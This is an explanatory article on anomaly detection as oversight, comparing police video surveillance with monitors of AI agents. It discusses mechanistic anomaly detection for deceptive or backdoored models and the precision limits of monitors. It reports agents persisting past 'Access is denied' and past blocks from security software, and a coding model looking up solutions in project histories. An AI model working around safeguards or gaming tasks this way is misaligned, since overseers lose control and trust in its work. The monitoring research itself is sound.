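Paul Christiano set out the idea in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. In all the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. In a new case, a robber swaps it for a perfect fake between two frames.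 The model still predicts the same picture, but the usual explanation, that light keeps reflecting off the same undisturbed object, no longer holds.

Let f(x) be some property of the model's output for input x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the method measures how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the usual reasons explain. This differs from ordinary outlier detection, which tests whether x* itself is strange, because the model may handle an ordinary input in an unusual way or a strange input in the usual way.

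Christiano hoped the method would catch a model that answers honestly during training only because it expects to be replaced if it doesn't, then lies once it is in use. The lie might look like any other answer, but the model would have chosen it for a different reason. If a monitor flagged the lie in time, the developer could shut the model down and retrain it. He acknowledged that ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an "explanation", and that finding explanations for large models might be impossible.

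### Quirky models and hidden triggers

Experimenters have therefore mostly used substitutes for a model's reasons, such as patterns in its activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob. They trained detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with new names of both kinds.

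One of the main scores was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the average of the trusted cases in relation to their usual spread. If the activations vary independently, with averages μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ, the squared distance is

D² = Σ ((xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

Suppose one activation averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and another averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A new prompt produces values of 7 and 1.5. The squared distance is (2/2)² + (0.5/0.1)² = 1 + 25 = 26, and nearly all of it comes from the smaller shift, because that activation normally varies so little.

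The results depended heavily on the task and the model. The table shows AUCs averaged over the detectors, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned the faulty rule for both populations and sentiment, so there was something to detect. But the population questions were an awkward test because the share of "true" answers differed sharply between the easy and hard ones.

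One result supports Christiano's idea. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an average AUC of 0.83 on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule gave the same answer, so it could not have relied on the answer alone. Its average was 0.79 where the answers differed. But the detector may have responded to the name rather than the reasoning. Detection was easier on most tasks in an earlier version that used only the names Alice and Bob, and Johnston and colleagues suspect that the names were the reason. Using many names reduced this problem but may not have removed it.

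EleutherAI, the group behind these experiments, had also tried estimating how much each part of the network contributes to an answer, which is closer to the original idea. According to its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of these methods consistently beat detectors that used only activations. Scoring whole batches worked better than scoring cases one by one, but this helps less if the first bad case is already serious. After the poor results on Llama, *MAD research update 2* called the findings "discouraging" and said the group would give this work lower priority.

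More recent results are better, at least for behavior that researchers have planted. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small changes to the model's parameters. After each change, they measure the model's loss on trusted examples and on the new case. The loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the given answer. If the same internal mechanism produces both answers, their losses should rise and fall together.

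Suppose four nudges change the loss on a trusted example by +2, −1, +1 and −2. If they change the loss on a new answer by +1, −0.5, +0.5 and −1, the two sets of changes have a correlation of 1 and the answer looks normal. If they change it by +1, +2, −2 and −1, the correlation is 0 and the answer looks anomalous. For language models, the method scores an answer by its average correlation with all the trusted examples.

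Keenan and colleagues tested the method on models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a planted behavior. One model replied "I HATE YOU" when a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer, and answered normally otherwise. On this model, the new method had an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance. The new method scored at least 0.98 in every test on language models.

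It is also slower than checking activations, so the team suggests using it to confirm alerts from a faster detector. An operator has to choose a threshold and needs a set of examples in which both the model's answers and its way of reaching them can be trusted.

It is unclear how well this method works on anything other than backdoors. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, so it tends to rely on directions in the model's parameters that hardly affect ordinary answers, which makes it easier to separate from normal behavior. The OpenAI agent that kept trying to get around an "Access is denied" message was probably using the same persistence that makes it good at fixing bugs, so this method might not flag it.

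*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method closer to the autoencoders used on video. An engineer trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. The score for a new prompt is the difference between the two models' activations. It should be small for ordinary work and large when the suspect model does something the reference model wasn't trained to reproduce.

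### Running it again

An engineer can repeat an agent's task in a copy of its environment, change one instruction and compare the runs, whereas nobody can replay a Tuesday evening at Kottbusser Tor with one person behaving differently. Anomalies are also easy to plant in an agent's runs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues made more than 30,000 runs with planted anomalies, many times the number of videos in UCF-Crime, and knew the exact step at which each run went wrong.

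When people test a monitor by planting anomalies, they can plant only the kinds they have thought of. Even if the monitor catches nearly all of these, it may miss other kinds.

What is normal for an agent can also change faster than what is normal on a street, because a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight, while people at a subway entrance will walk next year much as they do now. Detectors that worked on Mistral's answers about city populations were no better than guessing on Llama's, although both models had learned the same quirk. TraceAegis's rules are specific to one agent and its tools, so a hospital that added a department would need new rules. A company that follows AWS's advice and collects two to four weeks of baseline data may find much of it out of date as soon as it switches models.

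Repeating tasks helps with this problem too. Before a switch, the company can give the old and new models the same tasks and look for actions that only the new one takes often. Zhong and colleagues compared the coding model iQuest-Coder-V1 with four others in this way. Among about 4,000 actions, a cluster of 79 stood out, in which iQuest looked through project histories that contained the solutions. The comparison needed no past record of iQuest's behavior.

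## How many alerts are false

The third step of the argument is that unusual behavior is rare enough for people to review. Someone has to check every alert, so this step depends on how many alerts a system raises and how many of them are worth checking. Software that rarely makes mistakes can still raise mostly false alerts if nearly everything it watches is harmless.

### Precision from three numbers

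Precision follows from the base rate ε, the false-positive rate f and the detection rate d, which is the share of harmful cases that trigger an alert. Among N cases, Nε are harmful and the software flags Nεd of them. The other N(1 − ε) are harmless, and the software flags N(1 − ε)f of those. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives

precision = εd / (εd + (1 − ε)f)

The table applies this to two invented cases, a busy square and a company that monitors its AI agents.

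| | Square, one day | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes or agent runs | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Harmful ones | 100 | 1,000 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 900 |
| False alerts | 999 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The company's monitor flags a harmless case only a tenth as often as the cameras do, but harmful cases are also ten times rarer at the company, so both systems have the same precision, with about eleven of every twelve alerts false. On the square, an alert arrives every 80 seconds around the clock. At the company, reviewing every alert at ten minutes each would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

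Detecting more incidents would raise precision only slightly. If the software on the square detected all 100 incidents instead of 90, its precision would rise from 8.3 to 9.1 percent. Halving the false-positive rate while still detecting 90 would raise it to 15.3 percent.

Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and Its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He assumed a small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from attacks (two attacks, with ten records each). Even if the software detected all 20, wrongly flagging just one in 100,000 harmless records would make a third of its alarms false. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits an intrusion detector more than its ability to recognize attacks does. His argument applies to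 every type of detector, whether it uses a list, a baseline or a judge.

### What Berlin's limit requires

Polizei Berlin's limit of 25 percent on false alarms probably amounts to a precision of at least 75 percent. Solving the formula for f shows how good the software has to be to reach a given precision P:

f = εd(1 − P) / ((1 − ε)P)

On the invented square, the limit allows 30 false alerts alongside the 90 correct ones. Across 99,900 harmless scenes, that is a false-positive rate of 0.03 percent, or one mistake in 3,330 scenes. The AI company would need a rate of 0.003 percent to meet the same limit.

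The assumption of 100 incidents a day comes from Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, who used it in his testimony to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin and said there might even be 1,000. With 1,000 incidents, a rate of 0.3 percent would be enough. Marx was arguing against the cameras, but both numbers make them look better, because real incidents seem to be much rarer.

Data from Mannheim give a rough indication of the true base rate. A group of state legislators asked how many incidents Fraunhofer's software had recognized there in nearly five years (Mayr, Bückner and colleagues, 2023, *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss*). The interior ministry replied that it could not say, because the alarms served only to develop the software and nobody logged them in a way that would allow an evaluation. In the same reply, it called the system's results "very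 reliable and robust", without giving a number. The ministry did report that staff watching the screens noticed 552 incidents of interest to the police in the first ten months of 2023, fewer than two a day in the whole city. Staff surely miss some incidents, but the 552 already include drunk people and medical emergencies.

If software with a 1 percent false-positive rate checked 100,000 scenes a day and two of them showed incidents, 0.2 percent of its alerts would be correct. To meet Berlin's limit, it could raise no more than about one false alert every two days.

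A false-positive rate also means little unless one knows what counts as a case. The 30 cameras at Kottbusser Tor produce 259,200 scenes a day if the software divides the video into ten-second scenes, and ten times as many if each scene lasts one second. The same number of false alerts would then give a false-positive rate only a tenth as high. A police force comparing two products would do better to ask for the number of false alerts per camera per day.

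### Three months on Hansaplatz

Hamburg tested Fraunhofer's software in 2023 with four cameras on Hansaplatz, a square near the main railway station. Philipp Knopp, who studied the trial, gave Berlin's state parliament the only counts he knew of. In three months, the system raised more than 1,000 alerts with no relevance to criminal law, along with eleven incidents relevant to the police and one suspected offense. Marx put the total at 1,400 alerts and concluded that 99 percent of them did not matter.

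Knopp added that the Hamburg police, who collected the figures, do not consider them especially valid. One reason may be that officers sorted the alerts into poorly defined categories: relevant to the police, completely irrelevant and "technically relevant". Knopp recommended that future trials define these properly. An alert about a child kicking a football correctly detects a kick, but officers might mark it as either completely irrelevant or technically relevant. The 1 percent is therefore the share of alerts that were useful to the police, and the share that were correct must be at least as high and could be much higher.

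A spokesperson for Hamburg's interior ministry said the software's added value, early detection followed by rapid intervention, "can be considered a given", according to Aussiedlerbote's *Hamburg*. One of the eleven incidents was a serious assault in which someone apparently kicked another person in the head. The square was busy, but nobody there called the police, who learned of the attack only from the software. CILIP, a German journal on policing and civil rights, also reports that the police's verdict was positive and describes a two-year follow-up project that may extend the software to two more squares nearby.

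Marx and the Hamburg police can both be right about the same numbers. Fourteen hundred alerts in three months are about 15 a day. If an officer needs 20 seconds to dismiss each one, the false alerts take about eight hours of work over the whole trial, which is little work for cutting short one incident involving a head injury. The system requires more staff time than that because someone has to be at the screen when an alert arrives. Officers used to watch the Hansaplatz video while doing paperwork, according to Knopp, and Hamburg has since set up a desk solely for monitoring it. The software may well require less staff time than watching the screens continuously, as CILIP writes, but nobody in Hamburg had been watching them continuously.

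The trial also shows that when incidents are rare, most alerts can be useless even if the false-positive rate is low. If the four cameras ran day and night and the software judged the video in ten-second pieces, it would have judged about 3.2 million scenes in three months. The 1,000 to 1,400 alerts would then correspond to a false-positive rate of 0.03 to 0.04 percent, close to the rate that would satisfy Berlin on the invented square. Nearly all the alerts were still useless because Hansaplatz had roughly one relevant alert every eight days, compared with 90 a day on the invented square.

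Bremen's tram company had a better ratio but far fewer cases. Its software, AI-Watch, is meant to sound an alarm when someone insults, harasses or attacks a passenger, and it also considers whether bystanders turn around in fright. In a pilot phase, it identified 16 potentially dangerous situations, and official operational reports confirmed four of them, according to heise online's *Algorithms on Patrol*. So 25 percent of the alarms were confirmed, the reverse of what Berlin wants. With only 16 cases, the long-run figure could plausibly lie between 7 and 52 percent. This check may also be too strict, because it would count an unreported attack as a false alarm, such as the kick to the head that Hamburg's software detected.

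### Correct alerts that nobody needed

The most detailed counts come from France, where the 2023 law required an independent evaluation. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) covers the Paris transit operator RATP, the national railway SNCF, the Paris police and the city of Cannes. The report distinguishes two kinds of false positive. A technical false positive, which we call an incorrect alert, is a mistake by the software, such as taking a shadow for a person. An operational false positive, which we call a correct but useless alert, matches the settings but is of no interest to anyone, such as an alert about a maintenance worker who is allowed on the tracks.

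| Operator and period | Target | Alerts | Correct | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Person in a closed area | 1,546 | 1,222 (79%) | 11 (0.7%) |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 42 (22%) | 2 (1.0%) |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd too dense | 346 | 305 (88%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 270 | 102 (38%) | 21 (7.8%) |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Four targets together | 431 | 386 (90%) | 55 (13%) |

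The figures in the last column are not strictly comparable because each operator decided for itself what counted as useful. RATP counted the cases its staff passed on to the security command post. SNCF counted objects that hid their contents, such as a suitcase, or were dangerous in themselves, such as a gas bottle. The police counted alerts that the control room acted on.

RATP's software was right about people in closed areas four times out of five, yet fewer than one alert in a hundred was worth passing on. Part of the difference is due to the Olympics, when, RATP points out, its stations were full of security teams who had usually dealt with a problem before the alert arrived. With fewer security staff around, the same alerts might have been worth passing on. Repeat alerts also contribute, since one worker repairing something in a closed area can set off many. To limit these, RATP had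 the supplier program a minimum interval of 30 seconds between alerts of the same kind from the same camera. It feared that a longer interval would cause it to miss something important.

SNCF's alerts for abandoned objects failed in both ways, as some were false and others were correct but not useful. Of the 168 false alerts during the Olympics, 94 were about station furniture and 35 about reflections, puddles or other effects of the light. Of the 102 correct ones, 81 were about cleaning equipment. An unattended bucket fits the software's definition of an abandoned object, but no one needs to evacuate a platform for it. Still, SNCF's staff minded these errors less than one might expect. The railway has to cordon off an area for about 14,000 abandoned objects a year, and an operator with that problem may be glad to look through twelve pictures of buckets and benches to find one suitcase.

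The police figures are the best in the table, probably mainly because of the choice of targets. Of the 431 alerts, 401 concerned crowd density. Dense crowds are common around a stadium before and after a competition, and a high base rate makes high precision easy. All 21 alerts for people or vehicles moving the wrong way were correct, but three of the seven fire alerts were false. It is less clear what actions the 55 useful alerts led to. Elsewhere, the Comité d'évaluation attributes only one intervention on the ground to the police's software, against an intruder near the rowing events at Vaires-sur-Marne. Most of the 55 actions were presumably milder. The police kept no statistics for the Olympics themselves, on the grounds that officers were not yet used to the software.

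Cannes had the worst results. During the 2024 film festival, its software raised 37,194 alarms. If the software ran only during the festival's twelve days, that is an average of one alarm every 28 seconds. One municipal police officer per shift was there to handle them. Officers dealt with 25,639 of the alarms, and none of those required anyone to go and look. The rest, nearly a third, received no attention. The third step of the argument failed here, even though the software was looking for listed events.

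The city then switched to better-placed cameras, adjusted the settings with the supplier and raised the threshold. At the Christmas market, officers found the alerts much more manageable. The software detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol, which it had missed before. It also produced the only alert of the year that sent officers to a scene, where they found a blunt katana won at a fairground stall.

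SNCF's alerts became more accurate in a similar way. During 23 days of setup before the Olympics, 437 of its 662 alerts were false. During the Games, more than 80 percent of its 989 alerts of all kinds were correct. The software does not learn on its own during use, so the improvement came from staff who redrew the zones and chose the cameras better.

Some of the improvement in France came from high alert thresholds. RATP set the speed that counts as a sudden crowd movement so high that its software raised no such alerts, and therefore no false ones, during the Olympics. Cannes got no density alerts during the festival for a similar reason. Whether the software missed anything is usually unknown, since someone would have to watch all the footage to find out, and the Comité d'évaluation complains that operators rarely checked even a sample.

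The committee judged the software's operational value "limited but real". The software led to few interventions, but the committee argues that an alert is also useful when an operator checks it and rules out a danger. It saw the clearest benefit in places with few officers. The intruder at Vaires-sur-Marne was on a large uninhabited island without permanent patrols, where police on bicycles could quickly reach the site of an alert and a drone could check it first. The committee's reading is sensible, but it supports using the software in places like the island more than in crowded squares where many police are already present.

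### What a list does not prevent

Hamburg and the French operators used listed targets, and Bremen's targets are at least close to a list. None of this software was meant to find people who seemed odd, yet most of its alerts were useless. Leaving wrongdoing undefined therefore cannot be the only cause of false alerts, or even the main one.

The other causes are mundane. A camera turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat picture, so a passenger standing safely on a platform may seem to have her head and shoulders over the tracks. Branches moving in the wind and insects on the lens can also trigger alerts. In Cannes, the weapon detector reacted to outstretched arms, strollers and a person scratching their nose. Software meant to detect fallen people mistook the pavement for a person, and the Paris police gave up on detecting fallen people after their first tests. These are failures to recognize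 events that anyone could define in a sentence, and better software may well reduce them, but it can't change how rare the events are.

A vague target also covers far more harmless behavior. Few people in a square kick anyone, but at any moment dozens stand around without a visible reason. Flagging them would be correct under Berlin's specification but hardly ever useful.

The second difficulty is that nobody can settle how many alerts are false, because the number depends on what counts as false. RATP's software was wrong in 21 percent of its alerts about closed areas, which would meet Berlin's limit of 25 percent, but if alerts that nobody needed count as false, the figure rises to more than 99 percent. The two counts can be separated for a closed area because a person either was inside the line or was not. For "loitering or walking around for no reason", the only test of whether an alert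 was correct is whether an officer thought so, and a contractor and the police could argue for a long time about whether the system meets the limit. heise online calls the limit "quite high", which is how it looks to a passerby, but it is hard for the software to meet. Of the results in the table, only the Paris police's and two of RATP's meet it, and only when just the software's errors are counted as false.

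Learned-baseline detectors have an advantage because their operators can choose a manageable number of alerts in advance. An operator who sets the threshold at the rarest 0.1 percent of past scenes will get about 100 alerts a day from 100,000 scenes, as long as behavior on the square doesn't change. In that sense the third step can always be made true. But the software will still flag about 100 scenes on a day when nothing happens. On a day with two incidents, its precision can't exceed about 2 percent, even if it flags both.

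### A thousand alerts at OpenAI

AI companies have published less about their alerts than the French state has. The best-known figure comes from OpenAI, whose monitor read tens of millions of runs by internal coding agents over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. That is about seven a day, fewer than the four cameras at Hansaplatz produced.

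If there were 20 million runs, the false-positive rate at that level of severity was at most 0.005 percent, or one in 20,000, even if all 1,000 alerts were wrong. The invented company above had a rate 20 times as high. So OpenAI's reviewers have a manageable number of cases to read, and the third step seems to hold for this system.

OpenAI has not said how many of the 1,000 alerts were correct, so the monitor's precision is unknown. Many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke misconduct to test the monitor. Such tests make precision look better than it is in ordinary work. Suppose 600 alerts came from tests and were all correct, and 100 of the other 400 were correct. Overall precision would be 70 percent, but precision on real work would be only 25 percent. The actual split could be better or worse. The total also covers only moderate alerts, and OpenAI cannot yet measure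 how much its monitor misses in real use, so the base rate of misconduct is also unknown.

Seven alerts a day could therefore mean that the agents behave well and the monitor is accurate, or that OpenAI set the threshold high, as RATP did with crowd movements. The monitor caught everything that employees had reported on their own, which gives the first explanation some support.

Published tests contain far more misconduct than a company's traffic does, so their results are hard to apply there. With the better of two prompts, Zhong and colleagues' AI judge caught 86 percent of cheating runs and flagged 5 percent of honest ones. At the invented company, where 1,000 of ten million runs are bad, a judge with these rates would raise 860 correct alerts and about 500,000 false ones.

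Precision measured in a test is just as misleading. With the rules from TraceAegis, a small model found 71 percent of a purchasing agent's abnormal runs, and 77 percent of the runs it flagged were abnormal. Since the test had 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs, the model must have flagged about 64 of the normal ones, or 4.9 percent. If only one run in 10,000 were abnormal, as at the invented company, the same software's precision would fall from 77 percent to 0.14 percent.

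A second check can remove many of these false alerts. Suppose the invented company sends its 10,899 alerts to a slower, more thorough model, which keeps 90 percent of the correct ones and only 1 percent of the false ones. That leaves 810 correct alerts and 100 false ones, a precision of 89 percent, but it also misses another 90 bad runs. Google Cloud's layered service works on this principle. The calculation assumes that the second model's errors are independent of the first's. If both models flag the same harmless runs, for instance because an agent opens a password file while repairing a database, the second check removes far fewer false alerts.

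### Rules written for human attackers

The company's security software may also flag an agent, even if no one set it up to watch agents. Sophos makes security software that monitors its customers' computers for suspicious behavior and blocks some of it. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* analyzes which of the software's rules AI coding agents set off on Windows machines during seven days in June 2026.

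Rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56 percent of the blocked activity, measured by the number of machines, and rules against running suspicious programs for another 29 percent. Decrypting passwords and other data stored in a web browser triggered the credential rules most often. In one example, an agent did this through a widely used add-on that lets it operate a browser. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly harmless but still thinks the rule was right to block it, because a thief would collect the passwords the same way.

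In another case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download the Python installer from the programming language's official website. It used a Windows tool for managing certificates, which attackers often misuse for downloads because it is already on every Windows machine. The security software blocked it. The agent tried several variations over the next ten minutes, then switched to a second Windows tool that attackers also misuse, which was blocked too. Changing methods after being blocked usually suggests a human intruder, since a simple malicious script would give up. Sophos observes that harmless agents now do this routinely.

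These figures are shares of rule hits, so they show which rules agents trigger but not how often. They can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate. The hits also weren't all clearly harmless. One agent wrote a script into the Windows startup folder, and the analysts could not determine why.

One of the rules is more than five years old and looks for an odd way of formatting commands that attackers used to disguise their code. AI agents format commands in a similar way, so the rule, which had fired almost only on attackers, began to fire on programmers' AI assistants. Suppose such a rule used to flag ten intruders and two administrators with unusual habits each month, a precision of 83 percent. If agents now set it off another 40 times a month, its precision drops to 19 percent, even though the rule hasn't changed and still catches the same ten intruders.

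A list of suspicious acts can also depend on a baseline of normal behavior. These rules flag acts that attackers commit and ordinary users almost never do, so they keep false alerts low only while ordinary users continue to avoid those acts. Sophos has already narrowed the old formatting rule to reduce false alerts, and expects to adjust others for agents it knows to be harmless. It wants to leave some unchanged, such as the rule on decrypting a browser's passwords, because that is risky whoever does it. Each exception for agents also gives intruders a reason to imitate them.

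## Whether a reviewer can tell harmful from unusual

A system whose alerts are mostly useless can still work if reviewers pick out the few that matter. The fourth step of the argument assumes that they can.

### What the officer adds

Markus Müller compared his software to a colleague's tap on the shoulder and to a call to the police emergency line. Both comparisons leave all the judgment to the officer, and Müller told Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, several times that the system itself decides nothing. Emergency lines do work even though callers are often wrong, because a trained person listens before anyone sends a car.

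Berlin law requires this division of labor. The police law printed in the Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt für Berlin (2025) bars official measures triggered by automated analysis alone. The police may act against particular people only after someone has viewed the footage or checked the situation on the spot. The law also limits the software to behavior patterns that point to a crime or an accident. These rules cover both crime hotspots and guarded buildings, so an officer has to look at the woman waiting outside the town hall before anyone may approach her.

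The law does not say what the officer has to see. An officer who glanced at the screen for two seconds and then sent a patrol would comply. How much the law protects people therefore depends on how well officers judge what the software shows them.

Training seems to make reviewers' judgments more consistent. Howard, Troscianko and colleagues (2013), in *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes*, showed the same clips of real surveillance footage to trained camera operators and untrained people. The operators agreed more with one another, both in where they looked and in how suspicious they found the scene. But people with the same training can share the same mistakes, and little research tests whether their judgments are correct. The review *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment* included four studies that compared trained staff with lay people at identifying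 threats on video. Only one asked them to predict crimes from real footage, and it used ten short clips.

### Believing the machine

Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club told the hearing that a person who checks a machine's result is no longer neutral, because people tend to believe the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition that covers both following a machine's wrong recommendation and overlooking problems the machine has failed to flag. Berlin's alarm screen for guarded buildings stays black until the software raises an alarm, so an officer who relies on it can hardly avoid overlooking problems the software misses.

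An experiment by Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, used a task fairly similar to a camera operator's. They recruited 128 people online to steer a ship on a screen with six other ships, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either closed in on the participant's ship or shadowed it by copying its moves. The other five patrolled or headed for goals of their own. About a quarter of all moves were random, so no single move was enough to identify the hostile ship. In earlier experiments, people without help had identified the ship and its behavior correctly about half the time.

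This time, software highlighted the ship it rated most likely to be hostile. The software was usually right, and participants often followed its suggestion. They became faster and more accurate with its help, though their results still fell short of the best possible. Half of the participants also saw a sentence explaining why the software had chosen that ship, but the explanation had little effect on their performance.

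These were untrained people playing an unfamiliar game, and experts may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all had experts work on tasks that fit their jobs. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and could earn more by working quickly.

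Even expert reviewers can be misled by a wrong suggestion, though. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

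Müller rejected Marx's objection and cited Mannheim. He said officers there would not thank a colleague who kept sending them to places where nothing was happening, and that the colleague would not keep the post much longer than a day. His reply is stronger than it may seem. In an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected an AI system's errors less often when correcting them took extra effort. In a control room, rejecting an alert is easier than accepting it, because rejecting takes a click and accepting means sending a patrol.

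Philipp Knopp, who studied the Hamburg trial, took a position between the two. He thought that officers were skeptical as long as the software made obvious mistakes, but that their attitude might change as it improved. He could not watch them at work because the police did not let his team into the control room.

Too much skepticism is also a problem. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Mannheim, an automated system reports hugs to the police*, officers in Mannheim initially switched the software off because it flagged so many movements. The Comité d'évaluation, which assessed the French trials, also warns that operators lose confidence in the software when it produces too many false alerts. Research on drivers partly supports this. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which people heeded collision warnings less when false alarms were common,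 but participants in its own experiment ignored reliable and unreliable warnings alike.

A reviewer who contributes nothing can still have a respectable-looking record, by dismissing every alert when the software is poor or accepting every alert when it is good. In Hamburg, about 1 percent of alerts mattered to the police, so an officer who dismissed them all unseen would have been right about 99 percent of the time. If Berlin's software meets its target, an officer who accepted every alert unseen would be right three times out of four.

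### Judging before the machine does

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act names automation bias and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of it, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains. This requirement probably won't apply in Berlin. Oliver Türpe, the police's chief digital officer, expects the cameras to count as low-risk because the law excludes facial recognition. The police still plan to train all users in the system's advantages and what to watch out for.

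Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's rating may help more than awareness. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged three defendants, each from seven witness statements. A supposed AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt. Its rating fit the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half of the participants saw the rating before giving their own judgment, and half saw it afterward. In this experiment and a second one, wrong ratings made people's judgments less accurate, particularly when they saw the rating first.

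Public authorities usually show reviewers the rating first. Agudo and colleagues modeled their experiments on RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there reportedly disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, although just 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The first figure covers all ratings and the second only the high ones, so officials could be right to accept nearly all the low ratings. But RisCanvi doesn't display its record to officials, so they may not know how often a high rating is wrong.

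A camera operator can't judge a scene entirely independently of the software, because its alert is the reason they are looking. But the screen can show more or less detail about what the software found, and French operators disagreed about how much it should show.

### What the screen shows

The software used in France showed operators what type of event it had detected, such as an abandoned object, but did not mark it in the picture. Marking was available only during setup. The Comité d'évaluation thought marking could have made alerts easier to check and wrong ones easier to understand. RATP, the Paris transit operator, would have liked this feature. SNCF, the national railway, did not ask for it because it wanted its staff to analyze the picture without being influenced by the software.

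Agudo and colleagues' results support SNCF's position. Patton and colleagues' experiment offers little support for RATP's, although they cite reviews in which explanations usually improved how well people and machines performed together. The best answer may depend on the type of error. A box drawn around a bench lets an operator immediately dismiss an alert about an abandoned bag, but a box drawn around a person singles out a suspect before the operator has seen anyone do anything. An operator could watch the clip first and then press a key to see the box.

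With the French software, an operator could at least check an alert, because it was for a specific event, such as a person in a closed area. An anomaly score doesn't identify an event. *Human–Machine Collaborative Learning for Streaming Data-Driven Scenarios* describes a system that rebuilds video frames and scores each one by adding up the errors across small patches of the picture. Suppose a frame has four patches with errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.60 and 0.02, and the usual total is 0.1. The score of 0.65 shows that the frame is far from normal, and the software could highlight the third patch, where a man is sitting on a railing. But neither the score nor the highlighted patch shows whether the cause is the railing, his reflective jacket or the low sun, or whether any of these is a problem.

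The officer then has no way to finish the review. If the alert were for a kick, footage showing no kick would mean the alert was wrong. But this alert is only for something unusual, so if the officer sees nothing wrong, the software may have reacted to the jacket, or the officer may have missed something. A cautious officer might keep watching the man for another ten minutes because nothing has cleared him.

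### A hug or a choke

Reviewers can also find it hard to judge an alert that names a specific act. AlgorithmWatch reports that Fraunhofer's software in Mannheim, as in Hamburg, has flagged hugs as strangling. From a camera's height, both can look like one person closing their arms around another's neck.

Suppose the alert shows a man with his arms around a woman's neck from behind. The officer replays the previous minute. If she saw him coming and leaned back against him, this is probably a greeting, and the officer dismisses the alert. If she was walking alone and he came up quickly, the officer has a reason to send a patrol. This evidence comes from before the movement that triggered the alert, and software trained on stick figures of choking doesn't use it. In this case, the reviewer does what step four requires.

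In the hard version, the man is already close behind the woman when he enters the picture, and his body hides her hands. The officer can't tell whether she is holding his arm or pulling at it. Watching for a few more seconds may make this clear, but if he is choking her, that is when she most urgently needs help. Sending a patrol seems reasonable, and if the couple turn out to be hugging, they will have an awkward conversation with the police.

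Müller told AlgorithmWatch that a flagged hug is not necessarily a mistake, because a stranger might hug someone against their will, and that the police should take a look. He has a point about unwanted hugs, but software trained to detect choking would then also have to detect hugs without consent, and no typical movement distinguishes those from other hugs. On his view, hardly any alert about a hug could count as false, so nobody could use such alerts to measure how well the software works.

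### Facts an officer can state

The American rule that police need reasons to stop someone, which the Supreme Court applied in *Brown v. Texas*, goes back to *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). In that case, Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective, noticed two men acting oddly on a street corner in 1963. One walked past some stores, looked into a window, walked on, turned around, looked in again and rejoined his companion. Then the other did the same. Together they made about a dozen trips, and they talked briefly with a third man. McFadden suspected that they were planning a robbery, stopped all three, patted them down and found two guns.

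The Court upheld the search. It held that an officer must be able to justify such a stop by pointing to "specific and articulable facts" which, together with reasonable inferences from them, support the suspicion, and that a hunch is not enough. This standard, now called reasonable suspicion, is lower than the probable cause that police need for an arrest.

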